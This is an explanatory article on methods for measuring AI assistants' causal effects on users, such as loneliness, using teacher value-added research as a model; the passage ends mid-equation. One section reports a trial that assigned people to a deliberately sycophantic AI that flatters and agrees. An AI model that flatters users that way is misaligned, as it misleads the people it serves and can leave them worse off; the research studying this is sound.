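# Measuring an AI System's Causal Effect on the People Who Use It

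## What it means for an assistant to change its users

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers in ordinary language and helps people write, study, work or talk through personal problems. Its causal effect on a user is the difference between how they fare with it and how they would have fared without it, or with some stated alternative. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun trying to measure these effects on loneliness, learning and work. Many people could be affected. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, around a quarter of surveyed American adults and over half of surveyed British adults report using AI every day.

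An assistant's effect on loneliness is hard to measure because loneliness may also lead people to use the assistant. If it does, a survey of chatbot users will find many lonely people among them even if the chatbots have no effect. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. Those who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, but not less social connection, which Folk and Dunn measured on a broader and steadier scale. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution about it.

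Sorting is the non-random way in which people end up with one assistant, or one level of use, rather than another. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people with smaller social networks more often gave companionship as their reason for using a chatbot, but found no evidence that they used it more intensively overall. A researcher who adjusted only for hours of use would miss that difference. Headlines often leave out sorting. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) uses the causal verb "worsen" in its title, but its summary reports only that well-being is lower among people who have few social ties and turn to AI companions for emotional support. That would also be true if the unhappiest people were the ones who sought support.

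### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

Statisticians define a causal effect on a person as the difference between that person's possible outcomes with and without a treatment. Holland (1986) set out this definition in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credited it to the statistician Donald Rubin. Let Y<sub>t</sub> be a person's loneliness after a month with a chatbot and Y<sub>c</sub> the same person's loneliness after the same month without it. The chatbot's effect on that person is Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>. We can observe only one of the two outcomes, because nobody can live through the same month both with and without the chatbot. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

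Comparing a person before and after they use an assistant does not show how they would have been without it. The comparison works in Holland's example of a light switch, because the room would have stayed dark if nobody had touched the switch, and an earlier flick does not affect how the bulb responds later. But people can change on their own, and past experiences can have lasting effects on them. Someone who downloads a companion app the week after a breakup, for example, will probably feel better in three months with or without the app.

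Comparing users with non-users fails in a way that simple algebra makes exact:

*observed gap = effect on users + (users' average outcome without the chatbot − non-users' average outcome without the chatbot)*

The term in brackets is the sorting. Holland derived the formula for an effect that is the same for everyone; if effects vary, the first term is the average effect on the people who used the chatbot. Suppose that on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, future users would average 60 without a chatbot, everyone else would average 40, and the chatbot lowers each user's score by five points. Users would then average 55, so the survey would show them to be 15 points lonelier than non-users even though the chatbot made every user less lonely.

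### What random assignment buys

If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the part in brackets is zero on average, because the toss is unrelated to how lonely anyone was. It is also unrelated to everything else about them, including traits that no questionnaire covers, which is the main advantage of randomization over statistical adjustment. Chance differences between the two groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. The difference in average outcomes then estimates the average causal effect.

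Holland points out that when effects vary a lot from person to person, the average may be a poor guide to the effect on any one person. For example, a chatbot that makes half its users ten points lonelier and the other half ten points less lonely has an average effect of zero.

Some participants who receive a free account never open it, and some who receive nothing use a chatbot anyway. Researchers therefore compare the groups as originally assigned, regardless of who used a chatbot, because comparing users with non-users would again let people's own choices determine their group. The result is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered or assigned the treatment.

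To measure the effect of using a treatment, rather than of being offered it, economists estimate a complier effect (also called the local average treatment effect), which is the effect on people who use the treatment because they were assigned it. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains this with a computing course. Some people would take the course even without an offer, and some would never take it. An offer changes the behavior only of the remaining people, so the experiment can measure the course's effect only on them. Researchers can't identify these people individually, but they can work out their share from the difference in use between the offered group and the rest. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by that difference gives the complier effect. Suppose 60% of people offered a chatbot use it, compared with 20% of the rest, and the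 offered group ends up two points less lonely on average. The offer led 40% of people to use the chatbot, so the effect on them is 2 ÷ 0.4, or a five-point reduction in loneliness.

The division needs assumptions beyond random assignment. The offer must affect loneliness only through chatbot use, and it must not deter anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) showed that without a condition like the second, the method may not recover any meaningful average effect. The textbook chapter *Framework for Instrumental Variables* gives a simpler version, which divides by the share of the offered group who took the treatment. This version is correct only when nobody outside that group can get the treatment, which is a safe assumption for an experimental drug but not for a chatbot that anyone can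 open in a browser.

An employer deciding whether to buy accounts for the staff wants the intention-to-treat effect, since buying accounts is all the employer can do. The complier effect is closer to the effect of use itself, but it leaves out enthusiasts who would have found the chatbot on their own, and they may respond quite differently. An old result about schooling shows how much this can matter. Among American men born in the 1930s, each additional year of education went with earnings about 7% higher. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used birth dates, which determined how early a pupil could legally leave school, to estimate the effect of an additional year and got 9%. If able and ambitious people both study longer and earn more, the effect should have been smaller than the association, but the 9% estimate applies only to people who left school when the law let them.

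### Compared with what?

Holland wrote that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". "The effect of a chatbot" can therefore refer to several different quantities, depending on what the chatbot is compared with, and studies that seem to disagree may have measured different ones.

Most people have in mind a comparison between some use and none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who interacted with a companion chatbot with a control group and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Such a study still has to define "none", because people in the control group spend the time doing something else. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a trial in which Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned university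 students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A study that compared the chatbot with only one of these alternatives would have missed part of this result.

A developer choosing between two versions of a product needs to compare their effects on users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. They detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the results don't show whether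 all the versions helped, all harmed or none had any effect.

Whether more use has a different effect from less is a question about dose, and a trial can easily raise it without randomizing dose. In the same trial, participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study asked, and heavier users fared worse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so this finding is observational even though it comes from a randomized trial. Heavier users may have differed from lighter users from the start.

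Stopping use of an assistant reverses the effect of starting only if use leaves no lasting change, as with Holland's light switch. Someone who has let an assistant draft every letter for two years does not return to their old level of skill on the day they close the account. Studies of starting and stopping also draw on different people. A trial of starting often recruits people with little habit of use, while a deactivation experiment, in which researchers randomly assign existing users to stop for a time, recruits people who liked the product enough to keep it.

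One trial can include more than one of these comparisons, and they may differ in quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI (one that flatters and agrees), a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. The AI groups held twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks, while the group without AI only filled in a survey at the beginning and another at the end. Comparing the AI groups with one another isolates the effect of how the AI behaved, but comparing them with the group without AI also includes any effect of sitting down twelve times to think about one's problems.

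### The precedent of teacher scores

Education researchers faced these difficulties decades ago, when they tried to measure how much individual teachers contribute to their pupils' learning. *The Little-Known Statistician Who Taught Us to Measure Teachers* (Carey, 2017) explains that an excellent teacher with a very hard class may see lower test scores than a mediocre one with a class of geniuses.

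William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee, had read an article that gave statistical reasons why nobody could judge teachers by pupils' results, and he found the reasons unconvincing. According to Education Week (2000), he and a colleague, Robert McLean, wrote to the governor's office "more on a lark than anything else", proposing a method that an animal breeder at Cornell University had developed. The state eventually gave them three years of test scores from Knox County. *The Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System (TVAAS)* (Sanders and Horn, 1994) describes the central idea, which was to look at each child's gains from year to year, so that "each student serves as his or her own 'control'". A value-added score estimates how much a teacher changes an outcome, after adjusting for where each pupil started. Tennessee wrote the system into an education law that took effect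 in July 1992. The first reports, on whole school districts, came out in 1993, and the law set a 1995 deadline for reports on individual teachers, which the public would not see.

Other states copied it, and then the federal government encouraged more to do so. From 2009, the Race to the Top program offered states grants for using pupils' test data in teacher evaluations. From 2011, the Department of Education required a similar commitment from states that wanted relief from an unpopular federal law. *Are States Changing Course on Teacher Evaluation?* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the number of states using some measure of pupils' growth in evaluations (a wider category than value-added) rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 at the end of 2015. Teachers' unions challenged the evaluations in court. A federal law returned the decision to the states in December 2015, and the number had fallen to 30 in the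 National Council on Teacher Quality's survey, *State of the States 2022*. Tennessee's own law still requires estimates of teacher effects every year (Tennessee Code, *Annual estimates of teacher effects on student progress*, 2026).

The dispute raised two questions. The first was whether sorting biases teachers' scores. Pupils are not assigned to classrooms at random, and last year's test may not capture everything that influenced their placement. Economists argued about this for years, notably Jesse Rothstein on one side and Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff on the other. The second question was whether the scores predict anything that matters later, since a better test result is of limited interest if the gain has vanished by adulthood. *Value-Added Modeling* (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015), a review of the research, credits high-scoring teachers with later gains in their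 pupils' wages and college attendance. It relies there on the work of Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, and Rockoff is an author of both.

### How far the comparison goes

Both questions apply to assistants almost unchanged. People choose their assistants, much as families and principals choose children's teachers, and most studies measure something soon after use, such as mood or a quiz score, in the hope that it indicates something lasting. The basic remedy is also the same, which is to record where people started.

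The comparison is weaker in other places. Value-added scores compare teachers with one another, never with having no teacher. This follows from how the scores are calculated. Koedel and colleagues explain that standard software measures every teacher against one arbitrarily chosen colleague, while some researchers instead force the scores to add up to zero. That is tolerable for schools, since no one proposes to leave a class without a teacher. But the dispute about assistants is often whether people would be better off without one, and ranking assistants could not settle it, because even the best of five might leave its users worse off than a notebook would.

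Tennessee's pupils also took a common test every year in five subjects, with mostly new questions each time, and by 1994 the state's database held more than 3.3 million records. There is no such test for users of AI assistants, who come for tax advice, code or companionship, and nobody agrees on which single outcome should have improved.

Exposure to an assistant is also harder to establish than exposure to a teacher. Tennessee recorded which teachers taught each child and for what share of the time, and it excluded from a teacher's score any pupil who attended fewer than 150 days. Users choose their own assistants, often use several at once, and switch without telling anyone. A teacher also changes little from one year to the next, which is why Tennessee could pool three to five years of results. A new version can replace an assistant within months, sometimes under the same name, so pooling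 several years of data would average over products that no longer exist.

A teacher has a couple of dozen pupils a year, and much of the statistical work on teacher value-added goes into handling the resulting noise. A popular assistant has millions of users, so noise hardly matters. Bias from sorting does not shrink as the sample grows, however, so a huge sample will give a very precise but biased estimate of the assistant's effect.

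*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers in language technology to stop judging models only by their replies and to follow what happens to the people who use them. It calls for measures of how people's behavior shifts, records of interactions over long periods, and training methods that take account of both. It argues that researchers should treat a model as an intervention on human beings, as a clinical trial treats a drug, and stop giving it personality tests meant for people. One of its examples is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In a single conversation this may be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly conversations it may be a sign of danger. Tracking users over time is worthwhile because it would catch the second case, but the record alone would not show whether the assistant had made the depression worse, eased it or made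 no difference.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method does everything they want. Randomized trials can isolate a cause, but they usually last weeks, lose participants and study people who know that someone is logging their conversations. Field studies capture natural use over longer periods but do not support causal claims, and private companies hold most of the data. Simulations, in which a language model plays the user, put nobody at risk, but they become unrealistic over long stretches and cannot reveal a danger absent from the model's training data.

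## How value-added scores are computed and how sorting biases them

To compute a teacher's value-added score, a statistician predicts each pupil's test score for this year from the pupil's earlier scores and background, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the pupil's residual. A teacher whose pupils mostly score higher than predicted gets a positive value-added score. The weakness is that the teacher's score also includes the effect of anything the prediction leaves out, such as a private tutor.

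### Predicting and averaging

Koedel and colleagues write the standard model as a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In simplified form it is:

*Y<sub>it</sub> = a + bY<sub>i,t−1</sub> + cX<sub>it</sub> + μ<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>it</sub>*

Y<sub>it</sub> is the test score of pupil i in year t, and Y<sub>i,t−1</sub> is the same pupil's score a year earlier. X<sub>it</sub> stands for background, such as age or family poverty, μ<sub>j</sub> for the effect of teacher j, and e<sub>it</sub> for everything else. Researchers usually rescale test scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a teacher effect of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. The coefficient b is typically between 0.6 and 0.8. It is below 1 partly because tests are noisy. A pupil who did very well last year was probably a little lucky, and that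 luck does not carry over.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, computed value-added scores for teachers in a large American city, using about 18 million test scores from 2.5 million children. They first predicted each child's score from the previous year's math and English scores, ethnicity, sex, age, past absences and suspensions, special education, command of English, whether the child was repeating a grade, and the averages of these for the child's class and school. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score and averaged the differences across each class. Then they forecast a teacher's effect in a given year from that teacher's averages in other years. They left out the given year because a class that happened to do well on the day of the test would otherwise raise both the teacher's score and the result that the score is supposed to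 predict.

If the best teachers tend to get the pupils with the highest earlier scores, a regression that ignores teachers will attribute some of the teachers' effect to those earlier scores. Chetty and colleagues avoided this by estimating the coefficients b and c only from differences among pupils of the same teacher. The choice hardly mattered in their data, since value-added scores computed without this restriction had a correlation of 0.98 with theirs. It could matter more for AI assistants if users differ more between assistants than pupils differ between teachers.

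### Shrinking the average

A class of 25 is a small sample, so its average residual is partly luck. Shrinkage pulls the average towards zero, the score of a typical teacher, in proportion to its unreliability. The statistician multiplies the average by this factor:

*shrinkage factor = σ<sub>μ</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>μ</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>² ÷ n)*

Here σ<sub>μ</sub> is the standard deviation of teachers' true effects, σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of individual pupils' residuals, and n is the number of pupils. The factor is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance of a class average.

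*The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact* (Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov, 2021) estimates σ<sub>μ</sub> at 0.14 for math teachers in North Carolina. Chetty and colleagues got about the same in their city, where individual pupils' residuals had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. With 25 pupils, the signal variance is 0.14² = 0.0196 and the noise variance is 0.5² ÷ 25 = 0.01. The factor is therefore 0.0196 ÷ (0.0196 + 0.01), or about 0.66, so a teacher with a raw average of +0.20 ends up with about +0.13. A teacher with the same raw average but only five pupils would end up with less than +0.06.

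This version of the formula ignores shocks that affect a whole class at once, such as a flu outbreak or roadworks outside on test day. Chetty and colleagues could measure these shocks in middle schools, where a teacher takes several classes a year. In math the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.116, not far below the 0.134 for teacher effects. Adding 0.116² to the noise in the example lowers the factor from 0.66 to about 0.46, and the teacher's +0.20 shrinks to +0.09. Adding pupils to the same class would not help much, because the shock affects them all, and even a thousand pupils would only raise the factor to 0.59. Four separate classes of 25 would raise it to 0.77, provided that the teacher's own effect stayed the same.

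But teachers change over time. In elementary school math, the averages of two classes taught by the same teacher had a correlation of 0.43 when the classes were one year apart, but only 0.25 when they were seven years apart. Chetty and colleagues therefore give recent classes more weight.

Researchers can't observe σ<sub>μ</sub> directly, so they infer it from how closely a teacher's results in one year resemble the same teacher's results in another. Luck in one year should be unrelated to luck in the next, so they treat whatever recurs as the teacher's effect. But sorting can recur too. If a principal gives the same teacher the most promising pupils every year, researchers will count that advantage as part of the teacher's effect, and more data will make the mistaken estimate look more reliable.

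The scores can measure causal effects even if schools don't place pupils at random. According to Rose and colleagues, it is enough that no teacher systematically receives pupils who would do better, whoever taught them, than other pupils with the same recorded characteristics. (Their main model also assumes that each teacher has the same effect on all pupils, which leaves out match effects.) The records alone cannot confirm this condition, because it concerns things that nobody recorded.

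### Two assistants that do nothing

The same method can show an effect where none exists when people sort themselves between assistants. Suppose neither assistant A nor assistant B affects loneliness. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who choose A average 30 for loneliness and people who choose B average 50. Nobody's underlying loneliness changes over the following months. In a survey at the end, B's users are still 20 points lonelier on average than A's, entirely because lonelier people chose B.

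A researcher who knows about sorting will adjust for a loneliness survey taken before anyone started using an assistant. Suppose this survey has a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variance in scores among users of one assistant reflects real differences in loneliness. The other 30% is error, perhaps because someone slept badly or misread a question.

Now take two people who both scored 40 at the start, and suppose one chose A and the other chose B. The A user's score is 10 points above the average for A. On average, seven of those points are real and three are error, so a typical A user with this score has a true loneliness of 37. The B user's score is 10 points below the average for B, so by the same reasoning a typical B user with this score has a true loneliness of 43. The errors in the final survey are new and average out to zero, so these A users score 37 on average and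 these B users score 43. The researcher believes both groups started out equally lonely and concludes that B makes people six points lonelier than A does.

The regression gives the same answer. Among users of the same assistant, the slope of the final score on the baseline score is the variance of true loneliness divided by the variance of measured loneliness, which is the reliability, 0.7. The adjustment therefore removes 0.7 of the difference in starting points and leaves the rest:

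*false effect = 20 − 0.7 × 20 = (1 − 0.7) × 20 = 6*

Shrinkage would not help, because with a million users per assistant the factor is close to one.

Some value-added models fix the coefficient b at 1, which means they compare people's changes. In this example that would give the right answer, because the average change is zero for both groups. But people often sign up for something at an unusually bad time and then recover. Suppose everyone's true loneliness drifts a fifth of the way back towards the overall average of 40, so that A's users go from 30 to 32 and B's from 50 to 48. A comparison of changes would now wrongly show B reducing loneliness by four points relative to A. The regression, with a slope of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, would wrongly show B increasing it by 16 − 0.56 × 20 = 4.8 points. With only one baseline survey, the researcher can't tell whether people were going to recover anyway,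 and so doesn't know which method to trust.

Averaging several baseline surveys would cancel some of the error. If the errors are independent, the average of k surveys that each have reliability r has a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). In the original example, two surveys would raise the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82 and cut the false effect from 6 points to about 3.5. Three would cut it to 2.5, and five to 1.6. The surveys need to be some time apart, because a bad week would affect every survey taken during it. Surveys spread over months would also show whether B's users were already becoming lonelier or recovering before they started using B.

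Chetty and colleagues found that adjusting for pupils' earlier scores removed most of the bias in their school data. For several versions of their model, they estimated the forecast bias, which is the proportion by which predicted differences between teachers miss the differences that random assignment would produce. The bias was 66% with no adjustment for pupils' characteristics or earlier scores, and 45% with adjustment for background but not earlier scores. A model that used only last year's score in the same subject had a bias of about 10%. Adding last year's score in the other subject reduced it to about 5%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

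The same adjustment may work less well for AI assistants. Chetty and colleagues suggest that large schools place pupils mainly according to last year's test results and factors correlated with them. If a principal places children by the recorded score, the researcher needs to adjust for that same score, errors included, so its unreliability doesn't bias the estimate. People choose a chatbot because of how they feel, not because of their score on a researcher's loneliness survey, and the survey measures how they feel only roughly.

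### Future teachers and past scores

Jesse Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, showed how to test for sorting with ordinary school records. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what a child learned in fourth grade. If a value-added model estimates that fifth-grade teachers have "effects" on fourth-grade progress, something other than their teaching must be producing them. This is a placebo test, a check that a method yields no effect where none is possible.

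Rothstein applied this test to three widely used models with data from North Carolina, and all three failed. One model compared pupils' gains, one adjusted for the previous score, and one compared gains while allowing each pupil their own rate of progress. The false effects were large, with fourth-grade gains varying almost as much between fifth-grade classrooms as fifth-grade gains did. Rothstein concluded that these models' estimates could not be interpreted as causal.

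Such sorting could distort scores because unusual gains tend not to last. A child who improves unusually fast in fourth grade will often improve less in fifth, so a teacher who receives many such children may get a lower score than they deserve. Comparing gains removes fixed differences in ability between classes, but not differences in how fast the children were already improving.

Few of Rothstein's critics deny that the sorting exists, but they dispute what it implies about bias. Chetty and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the city they studied, but sorting on test results from two years earlier accounted for only about 2% of a predicted difference between teachers. The most extreme sorting possible would have accounted for 60%. A test score from two years ago adds little to a prediction that already includes last year's score, so classes can differ in their older scores without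 much effect on the estimates. Rothstein's own analysis had also found that adding the older scores made little difference. In correspondence that Chetty and colleagues quote, Rothstein called the findings "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias and said that the worrying case was sorting on unrecorded characteristics.

A more damaging objection is that the test can fail when there is no sorting. Goldhaber and Chaplin (2015), in *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, showed that it produces large effects of future teachers even when pupils are randomly assigned to classrooms. Koedel and colleagues add in their review that the test performs poorly in small samples, and that some of the sorting in Rothstein's results does not persist from year to year. A teacher who gets a strong class one year and a weak one the next will have a fairly accurate score once it is based on several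 years of data.

In *Using Lagged Outcomes to Evaluate Bias in Value-Added Models*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2016) used simulated pupils to show how a related test can mislead. They sorted the pupils by ability but not by rate of progress, so scores based on gains were unbiased. They also included shocks that affected several grades at once, as might happen if the honors curriculum matched the state test unusually well one year. Such a year raises the sixth-grade teacher's estimated score. It also raises the results of that year's fifth-graders, who enter sixth grade the next year. The teacher's score is then related to the new pupils' past progress, although nobody sorted them by it. In the simulation, pupils' past gains were 0.7 units higher when their teacher's score was one unit higher, although an unbiased score should supposedly show no difference. When the researchers replaced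 the estimated scores with the teachers' true effects, which are known in a simulation, the difference was zero. Past outcomes are therefore a much better check when researchers observe the treatment directly than when they have to estimate it from similar outcomes.

Rothstein's result is good evidence that schools do not assign children to teachers at random, but poor evidence of how much this biases the scores. Surveys of principals also indicate that assignment is not random. The objections to Rothstein's test do not show that the scores are unbiased, since a test can be faulty even when the scores are biased. To measure the bias, researchers need cases in which pupils get a different teacher for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

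### Teachers who seem to make children taller

Another kind of placebo test keeps the timing but uses an outcome that teachers cannot affect. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) used children's height, which New York City's public schools measure every year in a fitness assessment. They ran standard value-added models with height in place of test scores on a panel of more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders from 2007 to 2010.

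In these models, teachers appeared to have substantial effects on height. The standard deviation of these effects in fourth grade was 0.22, compared with 0.29 for math and 0.26 for English. Having a teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add about two-thirds of an inch, while the average fifth-grader had grown 2.5 inches in a year. Comparing teachers only within the same school reduced the standard deviation to between 0.16 and 0.17.

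Bitler and colleagues found little sign that the height effects came from sorting, with some teachers regularly getting children who were about to grow quickly. More than 60% of schools had classes that differed in earlier math scores by more than chance would explain, but only about 10% had such differences in earlier height. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Teachers' apparent effects on height also did not last. Their correlation from one year to the next was between about −0.17 and zero, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for effects on math.

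The remaining explanation was noise. To learn what kind, the researchers shuffled the children among teachers at random 499 times and recalculated the effects each time. The shuffled data gave effects on height with an average standard deviation of only about 0.05, so the chance mix of children in each class could not explain the actual effects, which were four times as large. Something was affecting whole classes together in a particular year, but Bitler and colleagues do not identify it. School staff, usually the physical education teacher, took the measurements, so some classes may have been measured differently. But similar effects appeared in a national survey in which trained assessors measured young children's height, which suggests that careless measurement in New York is not the whole explanation.

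These are the shared shocks that the simple shrinkage formula leaves out. When Bitler and colleagues used models with several years of data to separate a teacher's lasting effect from shocks to a single class, the estimated effects on height fell to zero in most versions. In the version that lets a teacher's effect drift over time, they fell to about the level found in the shuffled data. The estimated effects on math and English also fell, but their standard deviations were still between about 0.09 and 0.20.

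In Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?*, the researchers warned about the single-year models that many school districts use, but rejected the claim by critics of teacher evaluation that the study proved all value-added scores worthless. With single-year models, an administrator can easily mistake one good year for lasting skill. Multi-year models average out yearly fluctuations, but they also average out real changes, such as a teacher's improvement after training.

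The study is much less informative about sorting. New York's schools rarely group children by height but often group them by math results, so a model can correctly estimate zero effect on height and still be biased for math. The researchers similarly say that failing to find signs of bias doesn't prove there is none.

### A placebo test for assistants

To run Rothstein's test on assistants, researchers would need at least two surveys from before people started using them. Suppose they measure loneliness in January and June, and people choose assistant A or B in July. The researchers treat June's loneliness as the outcome, adjust for January's, and compare the people who later choose A with those who later choose B. An assistant that someone first opens in July can't have changed how they felt in June, so any difference must come from something else. In the original two-assistant example,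 where loneliness stays constant and each survey has a reliability of 0.7, researchers would find a difference of six points, the same as the false effect that the main analysis would later produce. The same test works for hours of use, with later hours in place of the later choice of assistant.

Such a test may well find a difference, since in Folk and Dunn's study a lack of social connection came before greater use of chatbots for company. If it does, a study with only one survey at the start and one at the end could have the same kind of error as the example.

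The main objection to Rothstein's test is weaker here. Researchers can see from a log which assistant someone opened and for how long, so they observe the treatment instead of estimating it. The problem would return if they first estimated value-added scores for fifty assistants and then checked whether the scores were related to users' earlier loneliness. Events that affect all of an assistant's users at once would then distort the scores, however many users there were. For example, an assistant popular with students will have many anxious users every exam season, whatever it does.

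Researchers could also run a version of the height test by checking whether an assistant appears to change the unemployment rate in its users' home towns. If it does, unemployment is changing differently where its users live than elsewhere, and that could also affect their well-being.

An assistant's users could pass both tests and still differ from other people in ways that matter. For example, someone could download a companion app because of a breakup that same day, before even a weekly survey had recorded the change.

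## The dispute over whether teacher scores are biased

Researchers cannot use ordinary school records to test whether value-added scores measure causal effects, because statisticians fitted the scores to those same records. When Chetty and colleagues compared their predictions with results in ordinary classes, a predicted difference of one point went with an actual difference of 0.998 points. They would have found a similar result if the scores had reflected only how pupils were sorted among teachers, as long as each teacher kept getting the same kind of pupils.

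### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Suppose researchers score teachers on ordinary classes and then assign new pupils to them at random. Let m be a teacher's predicted effect, μ the true effect, and λ the average rise in pupils' results for each one-point rise in m. Forecast bias, B, is defined as:

*B = 1 − λ = 1 − Cov(μ, m) ÷ Var(m)*

If teachers predicted to raise results by 0.20 do raise them by 0.20 on average, λ is 1 and there is no forecast bias. If they raise results by only 0.15, λ is 0.75 and forecast bias is 25%. A school that replaces low-scoring teachers with high-scoring ones would then get three-quarters of the improvement it expected.

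Forecast bias can be zero even when every score is wrong. Take four teachers whose scores include a lasting error, because each of them gets unusually easy or difficult pupils every year:

| Teacher | True effect | Error from sorting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| D | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

The two high scorers actually raise results by 0.10 on average, and the two low scorers lower them by 0.10, so forecast bias is zero. But A and B have the same score even though A adds three times as much as B. More years of data would not separate them, because the same error recurs each year. Chetty and colleagues call this kind of error teacher-level bias.

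In general, if b is the lasting error in a teacher's score, then:

*λ = [Var(μ) + Cov(μ, b)] ÷ [Var(μ) + Var(b) + 2Cov(μ, b)]*

Forecast bias disappears when Cov(μ, b) equals −Var(b). This requires better teachers to tend to get pupils who are harder to teach in ways the records miss. Chetty and colleagues consider an exact cancellation very unlikely. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replies that a negative relationship is realistic, and cites an estimate of −0.3 for the correlation between true effects and errors in North Carolina. With that correlation, the cancellation is exact if the standard deviation of the errors is 0.3 times that of the true effects. Even a partial cancellation would make forecast bias a poor guide to how wrong individual scores are.

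### Assigning classes at random

Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger published an experiment of this kind in 2008, using 78 pairs of classrooms in Los Angeles. The two teachers in each pair taught the same grade in the same school. The researchers randomly assigned them to the two classes, then compared the difference in the classes' results with the difference in the teachers' earlier scores. Scores that took account of pupils' previous test results showed no detectable bias. But the experiment was small, and Rothstein puts the standard errors of such experiments at around 0.2 or higher, so even an estimate of 1 would be compatible with forecast bias of nearly 40%.

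*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) reported a much larger test, part of the Measures of Effective Teaching project funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. In the 2009–10 school year, the researchers rated teachers in six American school districts, including New York and Dallas. The ratings combined value-added, which counted the most, with assessments of videotaped lessons and a survey of pupils. For the following year, schools drew up class lists, and the researchers randomly assigned them among teachers of the same subject and grade in the same school. The main sample had 1,181 teachers in grades 4 to 8.

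Many pupils did not stay with their assigned teacher. The proportion who did ranged from 66% in Dallas to 27% in Memphis. Some pupils changed schools or classes, some teachers left or took other grades, and some schools ignored the assignment lists. In Denver, some groups mixed teachers who had the certificate needed to teach Spanish-speaking pupils with teachers who lacked it, so the schools could not follow a random assignment. Across the whole sample, pupils whose assigned teacher was rated one point higher had an actual teacher rated only 0.293 points higher.

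The researchers corrected for this the way one estimates a complier effect. In simplified form, they divided the effect of the assigned teacher's rating on test results by 0.293. Their estimate of λ was 0.955 (standard error 0.123, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.20). The estimate was 1.04 for math and 0.70 for English, but the interval for English ran from 0.28 to 1.11. When they built the ratings without adjusting for pupils' earlier results or background, the estimate of λ fell to 0.23.

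Rothstein and Mathis (2013) objected in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project* that so much movement between classes had compromised the experiment. NEPC, the policy center that published the review, noted that other pupils and teachers had not taken part at all, which it said ruled out conclusive answers. Education Week reported that the reviewers also suspected that teachers of certain kinds of pupils were more likely to drop out.

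The division corrects for pupils who changed teachers, but not for those who left the study. About 13% of pupils had no final test score, although this was no more common among those assigned low-rated teachers. Among the pupils who remained, those assigned higher-rated teachers had somewhat better earlier results. This difference could be due to chance, but it affects the estimate of λ, which was 0.955 with an adjustment for earlier results and background and 1.34 without it. The reassuring estimate therefore depends partly on this adjustment, as well as on random assignment.

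The sample also left out some of the cases in which bias is most likely. Teachers could be grouped only if their principal considered each of them capable of teaching any of the group's classes, which excluded many specialists. For example, a teacher who gets the most disruptive children every year because she handles them well might have a badly misleading score. Kane and colleagues add that they could not move pupils or teachers between schools, so they did not test comparisons of teachers in different schools.

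### Following teachers when they move

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff avoided the difficulties of running an experiment by using ordinary teacher moves. In the city they studied, 30% of teachers taught a different grade in the same school the next year, 6% moved to another school in the district and 6% left the district.

Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one teacher is replaced by another whose value-added score is 0.3 higher. The average value-added score of the fourth-grade teachers rises by 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1. If the value-added scores are accurate, that year's fourth-graders should score 0.1 higher on average than the previous year's. If they score only 0.05 higher, λ is 0.5.

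Chetty and colleagues made this comparison for 59,770 combinations of school, grade, subject and year. They estimated:

*ΔA = a + λΔQ + Δu*

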